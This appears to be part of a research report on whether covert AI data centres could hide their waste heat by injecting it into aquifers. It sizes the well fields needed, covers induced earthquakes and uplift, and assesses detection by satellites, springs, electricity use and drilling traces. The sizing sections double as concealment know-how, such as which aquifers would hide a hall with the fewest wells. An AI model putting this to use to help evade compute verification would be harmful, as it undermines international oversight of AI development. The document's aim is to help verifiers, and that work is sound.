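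Earthquake risk depends as much on geology as on the operator's choices. The Michigan Basin, the Williston Basin in North Dakota and much of the Gulf Coast have many injection wells but no earthquakes linked to them. In the Michigan Basin, 30 wells had injected more than 200,000 barrels a month. An operator with access to old injection records could look for a formation where years of heavy injection have caused no trouble.

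### Húsmúli, where the earthquakes began within days

Geothermal plants inject water at rates closer to what a large computing hall would need. At Hellisheiði in Iceland, Reykjavik Energy opened a reinjection site called Húsmúli on 1 September 2011, with wells 1.9 to 3 km deep. Within about a week the flow reached 480 kg a second, which could carry 60 MW of heat if the water were warmed by 30 K.

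Small earthquakes became more frequent around 10 September. On 15 October, two magnitude 4 earthquakes struck within 40 minutes of each other, and people across the Reykjavik area, 20 km away, felt them. Juncu, Árnadóttir and colleagues (2020), in *Injection-induced surface deformation and seismicity at the Hellisheidi geothermal field, Iceland*, also found that the ground had moved by up to 2 cm. They compared satellite radar images from June 2011 and May 2012, and used satellite positioning instruments installed after the October earthquakes. Higher pore pressure and fault slip probably both contributed to the ground movement.

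The plant was extracting more water than it returned, and its reservoir pressure had been falling by 0.2 to 0.3 MPa a year. So an operator can remove more water than it injects and still cause earthquakes around the injection wells. In two neighbouring wells, the pressure rose by only 0.08 and 0.14 MPa, far less than the critical rise at Denver. The pressure may have risen more on the faults that slipped, since the plant was injecting water at about 2.8 MPa above the natural pressure.

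Gráuhnúkar, another injection site at the same plant, took an average of 170 kg a second in 2011, enough to carry 21 MW at a temperature rise of 30 K, but caused very little seismic activity. A geologist who relied on earthquakes to locate injection sites would have found Húsmúli but probably missed Gráuhnúkar.

Earthquakes have continued at Húsmúli. In its report for 2020, Reykjavik Energy described one of magnitude 3.3 beneath the site, the largest in the area since September 2016. The company had not changed the injection rate beforehand and thought years of production and reinjection had probably caused the earthquake. Its *Development of seismic activity at the Hellisheidi Geothermal Power Plant* records one earthquake above magnitude 3 in the reinjection field in 2021. In its report for 2023, the company counted another of magnitude 3 or more in its injection fields, and again had not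 changed the injection rate.

Iceland also has many natural earthquakes. One of magnitude 5.4 struck the area in 1998, eight years before the plant opened. ON Power, the Reykjavik Energy subsidiary that runs the plant, described a more recent swarm of over 500 earthquakes west of Húsmúli, the largest of magnitude 4.5. Geoscientists saw no sign that the swarm had a human cause, and the company noted that reinjection had not changed. A steady reinjection rate is weak evidence of a natural cause, though, because the company attributed the 2020 earthquake to long-term production and reinjection. Experts can disagree even about a declared site with published flow rates, so an undeclared well in a volcanic area could be very hard to identify from earthquakes alone.

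### The rising ground at Landau

The geothermal power plant at Landau, in south-west Germany, has a doublet with wells more than 3 km deep. It started running in 2007, and the ground around it began to rise in July 2013.

Heimlich, Gourmelen and colleagues (2015), in *Uplift around the geothermal power plant of Landau (Germany)*, measured the movement with InSAR, which compares radar images taken from nearly the same position in space. If the ground rises between two images, the radar wave travels a shorter distance and returns with a different phase (position in the wave cycle). They used 57 images from April 2012 to April 2014, most taken 11 days apart. The uplift covered a roughly circular area with a radius of 800 to 1,000 m, centred on the plant.

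The radar results agreed to within about a millimetre at most points with levelling, in which surveyors measure height differences on the ground. The largest rise was 4.5 cm by radar and 5.8 cm by levelling, at points on opposite sides of the plant. The radar result was too low close to the plant because the wave repeats after every 1.55 cm of movement, and the analyst can miscount the cycles when the ground moves more than about half that distance between images. Some images were also missing in late summer 2013, when the uplift was fastest.

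The cause was a leak in the injection well, which had no cement around its casing between 479 and 751 m. A model of the uplift put the source at a depth of about 450 m and the added volume at around 30,000 m³. A 10 MW hall would pump that much in just over four days, but a doublet without leaks would take the same amount out of the ground. Hot water also makes rock expand. Vidal, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-hydro-mechanical effects of a well leakage near the Geothermal Power Plant*, developed a formula that includes both the heat and the pressure of the leaking water.

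Surveyors at Landau measured a rise of up to 1.7 cm in October 2013, about three months after the uplift began. Cracks appeared at the plant in early 2014, and it stopped production on 14 March, eight months after the uplift began. The ground then started to sink. Heimlich and colleagues were able to date the start of the uplift from existing satellite images. A verifier could do the same years later at an undeclared site, where there might be no surveyors. Henrion, Doubre and Masson (2017), in *Towards an automatic detection of geothermal accidents with InSAR monitoring*, used Landau as a case for automating such searches.

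A well-built doublet at a computing hall would lift the ground much less. If 20 m of aquifer warms by 30 K and can expand only upwards, the surface rises by roughly 1 cm. For a 10 MW hall, the affected area would be about 0.2 km² after a year. Radar can measure such a rise over buildings and bare rock, but vegetation often spoils the signal, as it did south of the Landau plant. Seasonal changes in groundwater pressure can move the ground by a similar amount. The rise from heat would last through the seasons and spread outwards, so an analyst would need several years of images to distinguish it from seasonal movement.

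### Tracing an earthquake or uplift to its source

A search for covert wells can't rely on earthquakes, since most injection wells cause none that people feel. In the American study, only about 10% of wells were even loosely linked to an earthquake of any size. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a site has a covert disposal well, and that one such well in ten would cause detectable earthquakes. If seismographs detect nothing, the verifier's estimate should fall only to 47%.

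With better instruments, a lack of recorded earthquakes would be somewhat more informative. Wesson and Nicholson recommend equipment that can detect earthquakes of magnitude 0 to 1 at the bottom of a well. One seismograph may be enough to detect them, but finding their position and depth takes at least three. Factory noise can drown out such small signals, so some instruments may have to go into boreholes or farther from the site. Ordinary national records are less useful for identifying a particular building because their earthquake positions are imprecise. Weingarten and colleagues allowed for errors of 10 km in the central and eastern United States.

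If earthquakes appear, the verifier can check whether they cluster under the site and whether the area was quiet before. Evans could also compare them with changes in the injection rate. A computing hall would pump at a nearly constant rate, so the verifier might have only the date pumping began for comparison. Inspectors with access could ask the operator to vary the injection pressure and see whether earthquakes near the well became more or less frequent. Earthquakes several kilometres away might take months or years to respond.

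Uplift can also have several causes. North of Landau, the ground near an oil field was rising by about 1.5 cm a year, and had begun rising before the leak at the geothermal plant. Radar alone can't show whether uplift comes from a data center, an oil field, a geothermal plant or a waste-disposal well. An inspector would still have to check water temperatures and electricity use at the site.

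## How large a well field 10 MW and 100 MW of computing would need

A verifier looking for covert wells needs to know roughly how many there would be and how much ground they would warm. This section uses two hypothetical halls, one of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one of 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of these sizes if the operator actively conceals them. Much smaller halls have little reason to use groundwater, because at 1 MW an operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, which look ordinary from above.

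Suppose both halls run at full power all year above the same kind of aquifer, which is 20 m thick. Its hydraulic conductivity is 50 m a day and its water level falls by 1 m per kilometre, which gives a natural flux of 0.05 m a day, close to the estimate for Pawsey. Warming a cubic metre of this aquifer by 1 K takes 2.5 MJ. Each well can supply or accept 30 litres a second.

### Water and wells

The 10 MW hall needs 239 litres of groundwater a second if the water warms by 10 K, and 80 if it warms by 30 K. The 100 MW hall needs ten times as much in each case.

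With a temperature rise of 10 K, a 10 MW hall would need 239 litres of water a second, and a 100 MW hall would need 2,390. The smaller flow would supply the homes of nearly 140,000 people using 150 litres a day each, and the larger would supply 1.4 million. All the users of Winnipeg's aquifer were pumping about 430 litres a second around 1970. The flow for the 100 MW hall would be nearly as large as the flow into all of Long Island's recharge wells in the summer of 1944.

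At 30 litres a second per well, the 10 MW hall needs eight production wells and eight injection wells if the water warms by 10 K, or three of each if it warms by 30 K. The 100 MW hall needs 80 of each for a 10 K rise, or 27 of each for 30 K.

A real well can yield ten times as much as assumed here, or a tenth as much. USGS's *Idaho, Oregon, Washington* reports up to 5,000 gallons a minute from some wells in coarse sand and gravel north of Spokane, Washington, and one well that reportedly yielded 19,000 (about 1,200 litres a second). Elsewhere in the same county, where the gravel contains clay, wells yield only 100 to 500 gallons a minute. On a prairie in Idaho, USGS found yields of 500 to 1,200 gallons a minute from wells in confined aquifers and 2,000 to 3,000 from wells in basalt, a dark lava. The table converts these yields and adds the limestone under Paris, where the water is too hot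 to cool a hall but the wells show how much limestone can yield.

| Rock and place | Yield per well, litres a second | Production wells for 10 MW at 10 K | Production wells for 10 MW at 30 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse sand and gravel, Spokane | up to 315 | 1 | 1 |
| Gravel containing clay, Spokane | 6–32 | 8–38 | 3–13 |
| Confined aquifers, Idaho | 32–76 | 4–8 | 2–3 |
| Basalt, Idaho | 126–189 | 2 | 1 |
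| Limestone, Paris | 42–97 | 3–6 | 1–2 |

Lava aquifers would suit an operator who wanted few wells. Idaho State University describes well yields above 3,000 gallons a minute (189 litres a second) as not uncommon in the lava of the eastern Snake River Plain. The transmissivity there often exceeds 83,500 m² a day, compared with 1,000 m² a day in the hypothetical aquifer. At 189 litres a second per well and a temperature rise of 30 K, the 100 MW hall would need only five production wells. But this aquifer drains to the Snake River, so the heat could come out in springs, as it did at Nesjavellir.

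A geological map may not be enough to choose a site. According to USGS's *Ground Water Atlas of the United States*, wells in Caribou County, Idaho, yield from less than 20 to 3,500 gallons a minute. A careful operator would drill test wells first, perhaps in several places, and each well would give a verifier another chance to notice the project.

The injection wells may determine the total number of wells, because they clog more easily than production wells. Long Island's recharge wells each took an average of 9 to 20 litres a second, depending on the year. At those rates, the 10 MW hall would need 12 to 27 injection wells if the water warmed by 10 K.

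If one rig completed a well every two weeks, drilling 16 wells would take more than seven months, and drilling 160 would take about six years. An operator in a hurry could build the smaller field with one or two rigs but would need several for the larger one. The drilling would be cheap. At the $200 a metre that the designers of the Colorado heat store assumed, drilling 160 wells, each 100 m deep, would cost $3.2 million.

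### How much ground the heat fills

The 10 MW hall produces about 316 million megajoules of heat a year. At a heat capacity of 2.5 MJ per cubic metre per kelvin, that warms 12.6 million m³ of aquifer by 10 K, or 4.2 million m³ by 30 K. In an aquifer 20 m thick, these volumes cover 0.63 km² and 0.21 km². The 100 MW hall would warm 6.3 km² or 2.1 km² a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a 10 MW facility at roughly 2,000 m². With a temperature rise of 10 K, the warmed ground would cover more than 300 times that area after one year and about 3.2 km² after five.

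A 100 MW hall could produce more heat than a local aquifer can absorb. Douglas and colleagues cite an estimate that the Mullaloo aquifer under Pawsey covers 12.5 km² and averages 50 m in thickness, for a total volume of about 625 million m³. A 100 MW hall would produce enough heat in five years to warm all of it by 10 K.

These areas are calculated as if all the heat stayed in the aquifer, which is a poor assumption for one only 20 m thick. According to a standard formula for heat loss from a growing warm layer, roughly a quarter of the heat would have entered the rock above and below after one year, and nearly half after five. The warm zone would therefore be narrower than calculated, which would delay the warming of a neighbour's well in the same aquifer, but also taller, which would bring heat closer to the surface.

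### Keeping the wells far enough apart

An operator could put all the injection wells in one compact group and all the production wells in another. The doublet formula then applies as if each group were a single large well. For thermal breakthrough to take five years, the 10 MW hall would need 1.7 km between the groups at a temperature rise of 10 K, or 1 km at 30 K. The 100 MW hall would need 5.5 km at 10 K, or 3.2 km at 30 K.

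Chips cooled with warm water can keep running after breakthrough, so the wells could be closer together. If the 10 MW hall could run until half of its water came through warmed ground, a spacing of 1 km would be enough for five years at a temperature rise of 10 K.

Pressure limits how closely the operator can space the wells in each group. For a row of eight injection wells 100 m apart, standard well formulas give a rise in water level of about 10 m at the middle of the row. At the production wells, the level falls by the same amount, half the thickness of this aquifer. These changes are workable if the aquifer is confined and under enough pressure, but an unconfined aquifer might partly drain.

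The 100 MW hall could not use this layout with a temperature rise of 10 K. Eighty injection wells in a grid, spaced 100 m apart, would raise the water level in the middle by nearly 100 m. Water would probably burst out at the surface or crack the layers above, and the production wells would run dry.

The operator would have to alternate injection and production wells across a large area, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Each injection well would then have production wells on all sides, so the rises and falls in water level would largely cancel. Oil companies use this pattern, called a five-spot, to push oil towards their production wells. With about 520 m between each injection well and the nearest production wells, breakthrough would take five years and the water level at a typical well would change by only about 3 m.

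In this pattern, 80 pairs of wells would cover about 44 km², a square with sides of more than 6 km. On Long Island, an area that size would contain about seven public monitoring wells. With a temperature rise of 30 K, the 27 pairs needed would still cover about 15 km². A large military range could contain either field, but a company would need access to land owned by many other people, and pipes to connect the wells.

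### Electricity for the pumps

The pumps would use little electricity compared with the computers. In a sealed loop with shallow groundwater, the weight of the water going down largely balances that of the water coming up, so the pumps mainly have to overcome the difference in water level between the wells and friction in the pipes and heat exchanger.

Suppose this takes the pressure of 40 m of water and the pumps are 65% efficient. The power in kilowatts is then

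pumping power = 9.81 × flow × height ÷ efficiency

with the flow in cubic metres a second and the height in metres. The 10 MW hall would use about 140 kW for pumping at a rise of 10 K, or 50 kW at 30 K. The 100 MW hall would use 1.4 MW or 0.5 MW.

The estimate of 25 kW for Pawsey's pumps suggests that these figures are realistic. At the planned flow and the same efficiency, 25 kW would overcome a head of 29 m.

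Deep groundwater would take more energy to lift. USGS reports large wells in parts of Idaho, Oregon and Washington where the water may be more than 500 feet (about 150 m) down. Pumping from that depth for the 10 MW hall, with the water warming by 10 K, would take about 0.7 MW if the operator recovered none of the energy from the water as it fell back underground. That is 7% of the hall's electricity, which is probably too little to deter anyone.

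According to USGS, a well in young basalt commonly yields 500 to 1,000 gallons a minute for each foot that pumping lowers its water level. In such a well, pumping 30 litres a second would lower the level by less than 30 cm.

### The results together

The table shows the whole calculation for the 20 m aquifer. The downstream distances run from the injection wells to the thermal front. The lower figure is for the natural flux of 0.05 m a day, and the higher for the 0.25 m a day of the fast gravel in earlier examples. Both leave out the pull of the production wells and the heat lost to the layers above and below.

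| | 10 MW, 10 K | 10 MW, 30 K | 100 MW, 10 K | 100 MW, 30 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, litres a second | 239 | 80 | 2,390 | 800 |
| Water pumped per year, million m³ | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75 | 25 |
| Production wells, with as many injection wells | 8 | 3 | 80 | 27 |
| Ground warmed in one year, km² | 0.63 | 0.21 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Ground warmed in five years, km² | 3.2 | 1.1 | 32 | 11 |
| Distance between two compact well groups for a five-year life, km | 1.7 | 1.0 | 5.5 (pressure too high) | 3.2 |
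| Distance heat travels downstream in five years, km | 1.1–1.6 | 0.7–1.2 | 3.3–3.7 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Electricity for pumping | 140 kW | 50 kW | 1.4 MW | 0.5 MW |

In most of these cases, injection moves the heat farther than the natural flow does. In the slower aquifer, the natural flow alone would carry the heat only about 150 m in five years. The warm zone would be almost round, with the injection wells near its centre, so a verifier would have to search on all sides of the site. A smaller source such as Pawsey leaves a plume that stretches more clearly downstream. Pawsey's heat might take nearly 70 years to reach the Swan-Canning Estuary, which Douglas and colleagues place about 2.5 km to the west.

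The compact 100 MW layout with a temperature rise of 30 K is also doubtful. The water level would rise by about 34 m in the middle of the group of injection wells, so the layout would need a confined aquifer with strong layers above it, and production wells that could keep working if their water level fell by the same amount.

### The assumptions that matter most

The choice of aquifer affects the number of wells more than anything the operator can do inside the building. Warming the water by 30 K instead of 10 K cuts the flow, the number of wells and the area of warmed ground to a third. But well yields around Spokane differ by a factor of 50 between the poorest wells in clayey gravel and the top of the usual range in clean gravel, and the number of wells needed falls almost in proportion as the yield rises.

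A thicker aquifer also reduces the area of warmed ground. USGS reports that the gravel near Spokane is up to 880 feet (268 m) thick. If 200 m of such gravel held water and the wells drew on all of it, 10 MW at a rise of 30 K would warm only about 0.02 km² a year. One production well and one injection well could carry the flow, and about 320 m between them would be enough for five years. The pair would fit on an ordinary industrial estate. In 20 m of clayey gravel, a 10 MW hall with a rise of 10 K might need 38 production wells and more than 3 km² of ground.

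A verifier with limited time should start with thick, clean gravel and permeable lava, because an operator could hide the largest data hall there with the fewest wells, and because geological surveys have often mapped these formations already.

The exact heat capacity of the ground matters much less. *Impact of groundwater heat pump systems on subsurface temperature* (Pophillat, Bayer and colleagues, 2020) uses 2.888 MJ per cubic metre per kelvin for coarse sand with 30% pore space. Using that value instead of 2.5 would reduce the estimated area of warmed ground by 13%.

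Uneven permeability is harder to allow for because it can bring heat to a particular well years early. The distances in the table are therefore more reliable as averages than as safe limits.

### Checking the method against Pawsey

In CSIRO's simulations, thermal breakthrough occurred after 2.7 to 4.3 years at 2.5 MW. If the water warms by 10 K, absorbing that much heat takes about 60 litres a second. The aquifer is roughly 87 m thick, and its natural flow, with an estimated flux of 0.06 m a day, carries heat away from the production wells.

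The doublet formula can include this natural flow by subtracting its flux from the pumping flux at each point on the line between the wells. With this correction and a heat-capacity ratio of 0.6, the formula gives breakthrough after 2.7 years for wells 250 m apart and 4.3 years for wells 300 m apart. These are plausible distances for a research site, so the simple method agrees reasonably well with the detailed model.

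The wells may be closer together, though. Douglas and colleagues report that only about 2 hectares were set aside for the centre, and at a spacing of 200 m the simple method gives 1.6 years. That estimate would be too pessimistic by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. This would not be surprising, because the detailed simulations let heat and water pass into the aquifer above, whereas the simple method keeps both in one layer.

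Without the natural flow, the wells would have to be about 305 to 385 m apart to match the simulations. For a hypothetical site, it is probably safest to treat a calculated breakthrough time as correct to within a factor of two or three.

### What "capacity" can mean

How much heat an aquifer can take can mean the flow its wells can accept, the heat it can store before thermal breakthrough, or the heat it can absorb without anyone noticing. The answers can be very different at the same site.

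Suppose an operator has eight production wells and eight injection wells in the 20 m aquifer, with 1 km between the two groups. A neighbour has a well 500 m from the injection wells, on the side away from the production wells. The computers allow a temperature rise of 30 K.

- The wells can accept 240 litres a second, which carries 30 MW.
- To delay breakthrough for five years, the operator can run the hall at only 10 MW.
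- To keep the neighbour's well from warming by more than 1 K in five years, the hall can run at only about 5.5 MW.

For a two-year project, the wells could still carry 30 MW, while the breakthrough limit would rise to 25 MW and the limit set by the neighbour to about 14 MW. A verifier who counted the wells would know only the 30 MW figure, which is a useful upper limit, but the hall might be much smaller.

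The estimate for the neighbour's well takes account of the blurred edge of the warm zone. Pophillat, Attard and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical solutions for predicting thermal plumes of groundwater heat pump systems*, give a formula for water spreading evenly from one injection well, without natural flow. In slightly rearranged form, it is

warming at distance r ÷ temperature rise = ½ erfc[(r² − R²) ÷ (2 × √(4αR³/3 + 2κtR²))]

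where

- R is the distance from the injection well to the thermal front;
- t is the time since injection began;
- α is the dispersivity, a length that describes how strongly uneven ground mixes warm and cool water, with a value of 5 m in this estimate;
- κ is the thermal diffusivity, which describes how fast heat spreads by conduction;
- erfc is a standard function that equals 1 at the front and falls towards 0 farther out.

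At the front, the warming is half the temperature rise. For the 10 MW hall with a rise of 30 K, the neighbour's well warms by 1 K after 2.8 years, and the front reaches it after 3.7 years. Detecting 0.1 K instead of 1 K would lower the five-year limit only slightly, from about 5.5 MW to 4.9 MW, so near a large source, distance matters much more than the precision of the thermometer.

Pophillat and colleagues found that this formula agreed well with numerical models over 120 days. They also tested a simpler formula that officials in the German state of Baden-Württemberg recommend for systems that extract or inject less than 45,000 kWh of heat a year. A 10 MW hall would release that much heat in four and a half hours, so a regulator who normally handles small heat pumps might have no suitable quick method for assessing one.

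### Whether groundwater can dilute the heat

Fast groundwater can dilute the heat from a small source. Pophillat and colleagues simulated 20 years of a building putting heat into the ground only in summer, at a rate that would average about 0.2 MW over the year in a 20 m aquifer. The area that warmed by more than 1 K was 1,463 m long when the groundwater moved 0.5 m a day, but only 623 m long and 46 m wide when it moved 1 m a day. At 10 m a day, mixing with cool water made this area very small.

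The mixing is hard to predict. When they changed only the dispersivity across the direction of flow, the plume length varied between 177 and 1,655 m. Their model left out heat loss to the layers above and below, which would have shortened all the plumes. They also warned regulators against relying on a single arbitrary temperature threshold.

Dilution is much less effective at cooling the plume from a large hall, because cool water mixes in mainly from the sides. In one formula that Pophillat and colleagues tested, the distance needed to cool the middle of a plume grows with the square of the plume's width. The width grows in proportion to the flow, so the plume from a hall with ten times the power needs a hundred times the distance. In practice, conduction up and down would probably cool such a plume before dilution did.

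The total volume of groundwater can also be a poor guide to local warming. The top 150 m of the Snake River Plain aquifer hold an estimated 200 to 300 million acre-feet of water (about 250 to 370 km³), according to Idaho State University. Five years of heat from a 100 MW hall would warm that water by less than 0.02 K if it mixed evenly. But the heat would enter at a few wells and follow particular paths through the lava, where the water could warm by many degrees.

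The 1 K threshold suits some places better than others. A rise of 1 K might stand out in open country but could seem ordinary under a city where the groundwater is already several degrees too warm. England's Environment Agency used 1°C as the edge of a plume in its modelling, and rules there have recognised heat as a groundwater pollutant since October 2023.

To keep warming below 1 K by dilution alone, the 10 MW hall would need about 2,390 litres of groundwater a second. In the fast gravel, a strip of aquifer 1 km wide carries only about 58 litres a second, enough for 0.24 MW. The hall would need the natural flow from a strip about 41 km wide in the gravel, or more than 200 km wide in the slower aquifer.

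## What satellites, springs and inspectors would show

A 10 MW data hall that warms its groundwater by 30 K would heat about 1 km² of ground in five years. The surface above it would warm too little to stand out in satellite images, although an area that size is large enough to see from space. A verifier would be more likely to find the warm water in a spring or well, or notice the building's power supply, chips and staff.

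### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that verifiers could detect most facilities above about 10 MW if nobody was trying to hide them. The figure comes from a single test of a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four sites below 10 MW in the sample, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore can't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail.

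A perfect score above 10 MW doesn't prove that a classifier would find every site of that size. A classifier that finds all 30 sites in a test could have a true miss rate as high as 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an actively hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They call concealment "under-investigated", and the classifier test provides little evidence about a hall without visible cooling equipment.

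Other researchers put the limit at a similar size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether the services could locate sites of 1,000. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW. Twenty such clusters might together carry out one large training run. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding buildings.

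The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found ordinary satellite photographs useful for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Satellite photographs also don't show what is inside a building.

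Teague and colleagues rank underground sites above underwater ones as an evasion route mainly because technicians can reach the equipment. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues compare the two options only briefly and do not estimate how an underground hall would get rid of its heat.

### How much the surface warms

Heat from a warm aquifer reaches the surface by conduction through the ground above. Once the flow has settled down,

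heat flow = thermal conductivity × warming ÷ depth

Wet sand has a thermal conductivity of about 2 watts per metre per kelvin. If the top of the plume is 10 m down and 10 K warmer than before, about 2 extra watts reach each square metre of the surface. The surface warms until it loses that extra heat to the air and sky. Open ground loses roughly 10 to 20 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, so the surface becomes only 0.1 to 0.2 K warmer.

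The table gives the same estimate for other depths and temperatures. The last column shows how long the heat flow at the surface takes to reach half its final value.

| Depth to the warm layer | Warming of the layer | Heat flow at the surface | Surface warming | Time to half the final flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 K | 2 W/m² | 0.1–0.2 K | 8 months |
| 10 m | 30 K | 6 W/m² | 0.3–0.6 K | 8 months |
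| 50 m | 10 K | 0.4 W/m² | 0.02–0.04 K | 17 years |
| 50 m | 30 K | 1.2 W/m² | 0.06–0.12 K | 17 years |
| 100 m | 30 K | 0.6 W/m² | 0.03–0.06 K | nearly 70 years |

These times are shorter than those from the rule of thumb used for Winnipeg, which gives the time rock at a certain distance takes to warm by about half as much as the source. A noticeable heat flow can reach the surface before then.

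If the plume is 50 m deep or more, a data center could open, run for several years and close before the surface changed measurably. A plume at 10 m adds 2 watts per square metre, which is small compared with sunlight, which averages over 100 in most inhabited places. Differences in soil moisture could also hide the warming, since a wet field can easily be several degrees cooler than a dry one beside it.

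### What thermal satellites can see

A satellite's main difficulty would be distinguishing a rise of 0.1 or 0.2 K from normal variation. Teague and colleagues use 0.3 to 0.5 K as the natural variability of sea-surface temperature in the steadier ocean basins, and land temperatures vary much more. The size of the warm area is less of a problem. Landsat-8, a US satellite that measures heat, has a thermal resolution of 100 m, and after one year the 10 MW hall would have warmed the ground under about 20 of its pixels.

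A more sensitive satellite would not solve this. Averaging many night images reduces random errors, but a damp field or a new car park changes the temperature in every image. An analyst could compare images from before and after a suspected site opened, but would have to rule out every change in vegetation, drainage and land use as the cause of any difference.

Thermal surveys can map natural geothermal ground because it is hot near the surface. If the soil 1 m down is 80 K warmer than normal, conduction alone carries 160 watts per square metre to the surface, enough to warm it by 8 to 16 K. Rising steam can add more heat. The same surveys might detect nothing above a groundwater plume, where the ground near the surface is much cooler.

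The contrast with cooling equipment is even greater. Epoch AI estimated the cooling at a Google building in Omaha at 210.5 MW. Each fan there would release about 15 MW through a 24 m² opening, or roughly 630,000 watts per square metre, which is about 300,000 times the heat flow above the plume at 10 m depth.

Snow might make weak heat easier to see. If the bottom of the snow is at its melting point, 2 watts per square metre melts about 0.5 mm of water a day, or 5 cm over 100 days. Thin snow could therefore disappear sooner, and ordinary satellite photographs might show the bare patch. But wind and sun also clear snow unevenly, so the patch would be evidence of waste heat only if it returned for several winters and was absent from photographs taken before the site opened.

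Thermal satellites are more useful for studying a particular building. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 m, which can show whether chillers and substation equipment are working, and uses a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, as its example. SatVu sells this service to investors, and the piece doesn't state the smallest temperature difference the images can show. It also advertises monitoring in any weather, although clouds block thermal infrared.

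A groundwater-cooled hall would have no chillers running outside, but its transformers would still give off heat. Transformers typically lose up to about 1% of the electricity that passes through them, so those serving a 10 MW hall might release 50 to 100 kW from a small area.

A lack of detectable waste heat above ground could be evidence that a site is sending it underground. A building that uses 10 MW of electricity has to release nearly 10 MW of heat unless it stores energy in a product, as an aluminium smelter does. If a verifier knew how much electricity a warehouse used and could see no way for that much heat to leave, underground disposal would be one of the few remaining explanations.

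### Springs and streams

Warm groundwater is easier to detect where it reaches the surface, since soil no longer covers it. Hydrologists already use thermal cameras on aircraft and drones to find springs, because groundwater often differs in temperature from the stream it enters.

The power formula gives a rough limit on the size of stream in which such a survey could detect the heat. If all the heat from a 10 MW hall entered a stream flowing at 1 m³ a second, the water would warm by 2.4 K. At 10 m³ a second, it would warm by only 0.24 K. Because of reflections, shade and uneven mixing, about half a degree is a reasonable detection threshold for an airborne survey. After full mixing, the heat from a 10 MW hall would then be detectable in streams of up to about 5 m³ a second, and the heat from a 100 MW hall in streams of up to about 48 m³ a second.

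Close to the spring, before the water has mixed, the temperature difference could be many degrees even in a large river. A thermal camera measures only the surface of the water, so it can miss a cold spring on a river bed. It is less likely to miss a warm spring because warm water floats, as it does along the shore of Lake Thingvallavatn in Iceland.

The camera also needs enough detail to separate the stream from its banks. A stream has to be roughly 10 m wide before some 3.5 m pixels contain only water, and a few hundred metres wide before some of Landsat's do. Because 10 MW would warm small streams most, a surveyor would need an aircraft or a drone, and permission to fly it.

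In winter, ordinary groundwater at 10 to 15°C is warmer than a cold stream, so a thermal survey from the air would find many harmless springs. In summer the same groundwater is cooler than the stream, and a spring warmer than the stream would be unusual. A spring that had warmed only to the stream's summer temperature would not show up on a summer flight but would be clear in winter. Two flights six months apart would therefore be much more informative than one.

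Lakes and seas dilute the heat more. Teague and colleagues describe satellite images that tracked warm water up to 100 km from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea. But that plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and probably discards over 1,000 times as much heat as a 10 MW data hall.

In calm fresh water, 150 MW of heat released across a width of 300 m would warm the water by an estimated 0.7 K if it mixed to a depth of 35 m, or 2.4 K if it mixed only to 10 m. In the same conditions, 10 MW would warm it by 0.16 K at most. If that 10 MW instead came out along 100 m of shore and stayed in the top 2 m, the same formula gives 2.4 K.

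A spring survey can detect heat only after it arrives. In the hypothetical aquifer used for the sizing calculation, the thermal front from a 10 MW hall with a temperature rise of 30 K travels 0.7 to 1.2 km in five years, so a stream 2 km away would not have warmed by then. The first warm water would also carry only part of the hall's heat, because much of the rest would still be underground. A survey that finds no warming soon after a site opens is therefore weak evidence that no heat is being injected, but repeating the survey every few years would be cheap compared with drilling.

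### Traces other than heat

A data center project that buries its heat still leaves other traces. The table lists them for the hypothetical 10 MW hall, assuming a single rig that takes two weeks to drill each well.

| Trace | When someone could notice it | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rig | For about three months with a temperature rise of 30 K, or seven months with 10 K | Irrigation, water supply, mineral exploration |
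| Wellheads | For as long as the wells exist | Irrigation, water supply, heat pumps |
| Pipe trenches, up to 1 km or more in length | During construction, and sometimes later as a line in the vegetation | Water mains, drains, gas pipes |
| Power line and substation | From construction onwards | Cold stores, factories, bitcoin mines |
| About 10,000 AI chips | When someone sells, ships or repairs them | A declared data center |
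| Drillers, suppliers and technicians | At every stage | Any large building project |

Satellite photographs are probably most useful for detecting construction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that old images are easier to obtain than new ones, so a verifier could search for rigs and trenches years afterwards. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing a 1,000 km² valley once would cost at least $15,000, and a rig that stayed for three months could arrive and leave between two photographs.

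Aerial photographs can reveal unauthorised equipment at a known site. In 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Finding an unknown site would be much harder.

Electricity use narrows the search but doesn't identify a data center. A computing hall draws nearly the same power day and night, as do many chemical plants, paper mills and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A 10 MW hall would not look unusual among them. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to sites with very high or unexplained electricity use, including smelters and desalination plants.

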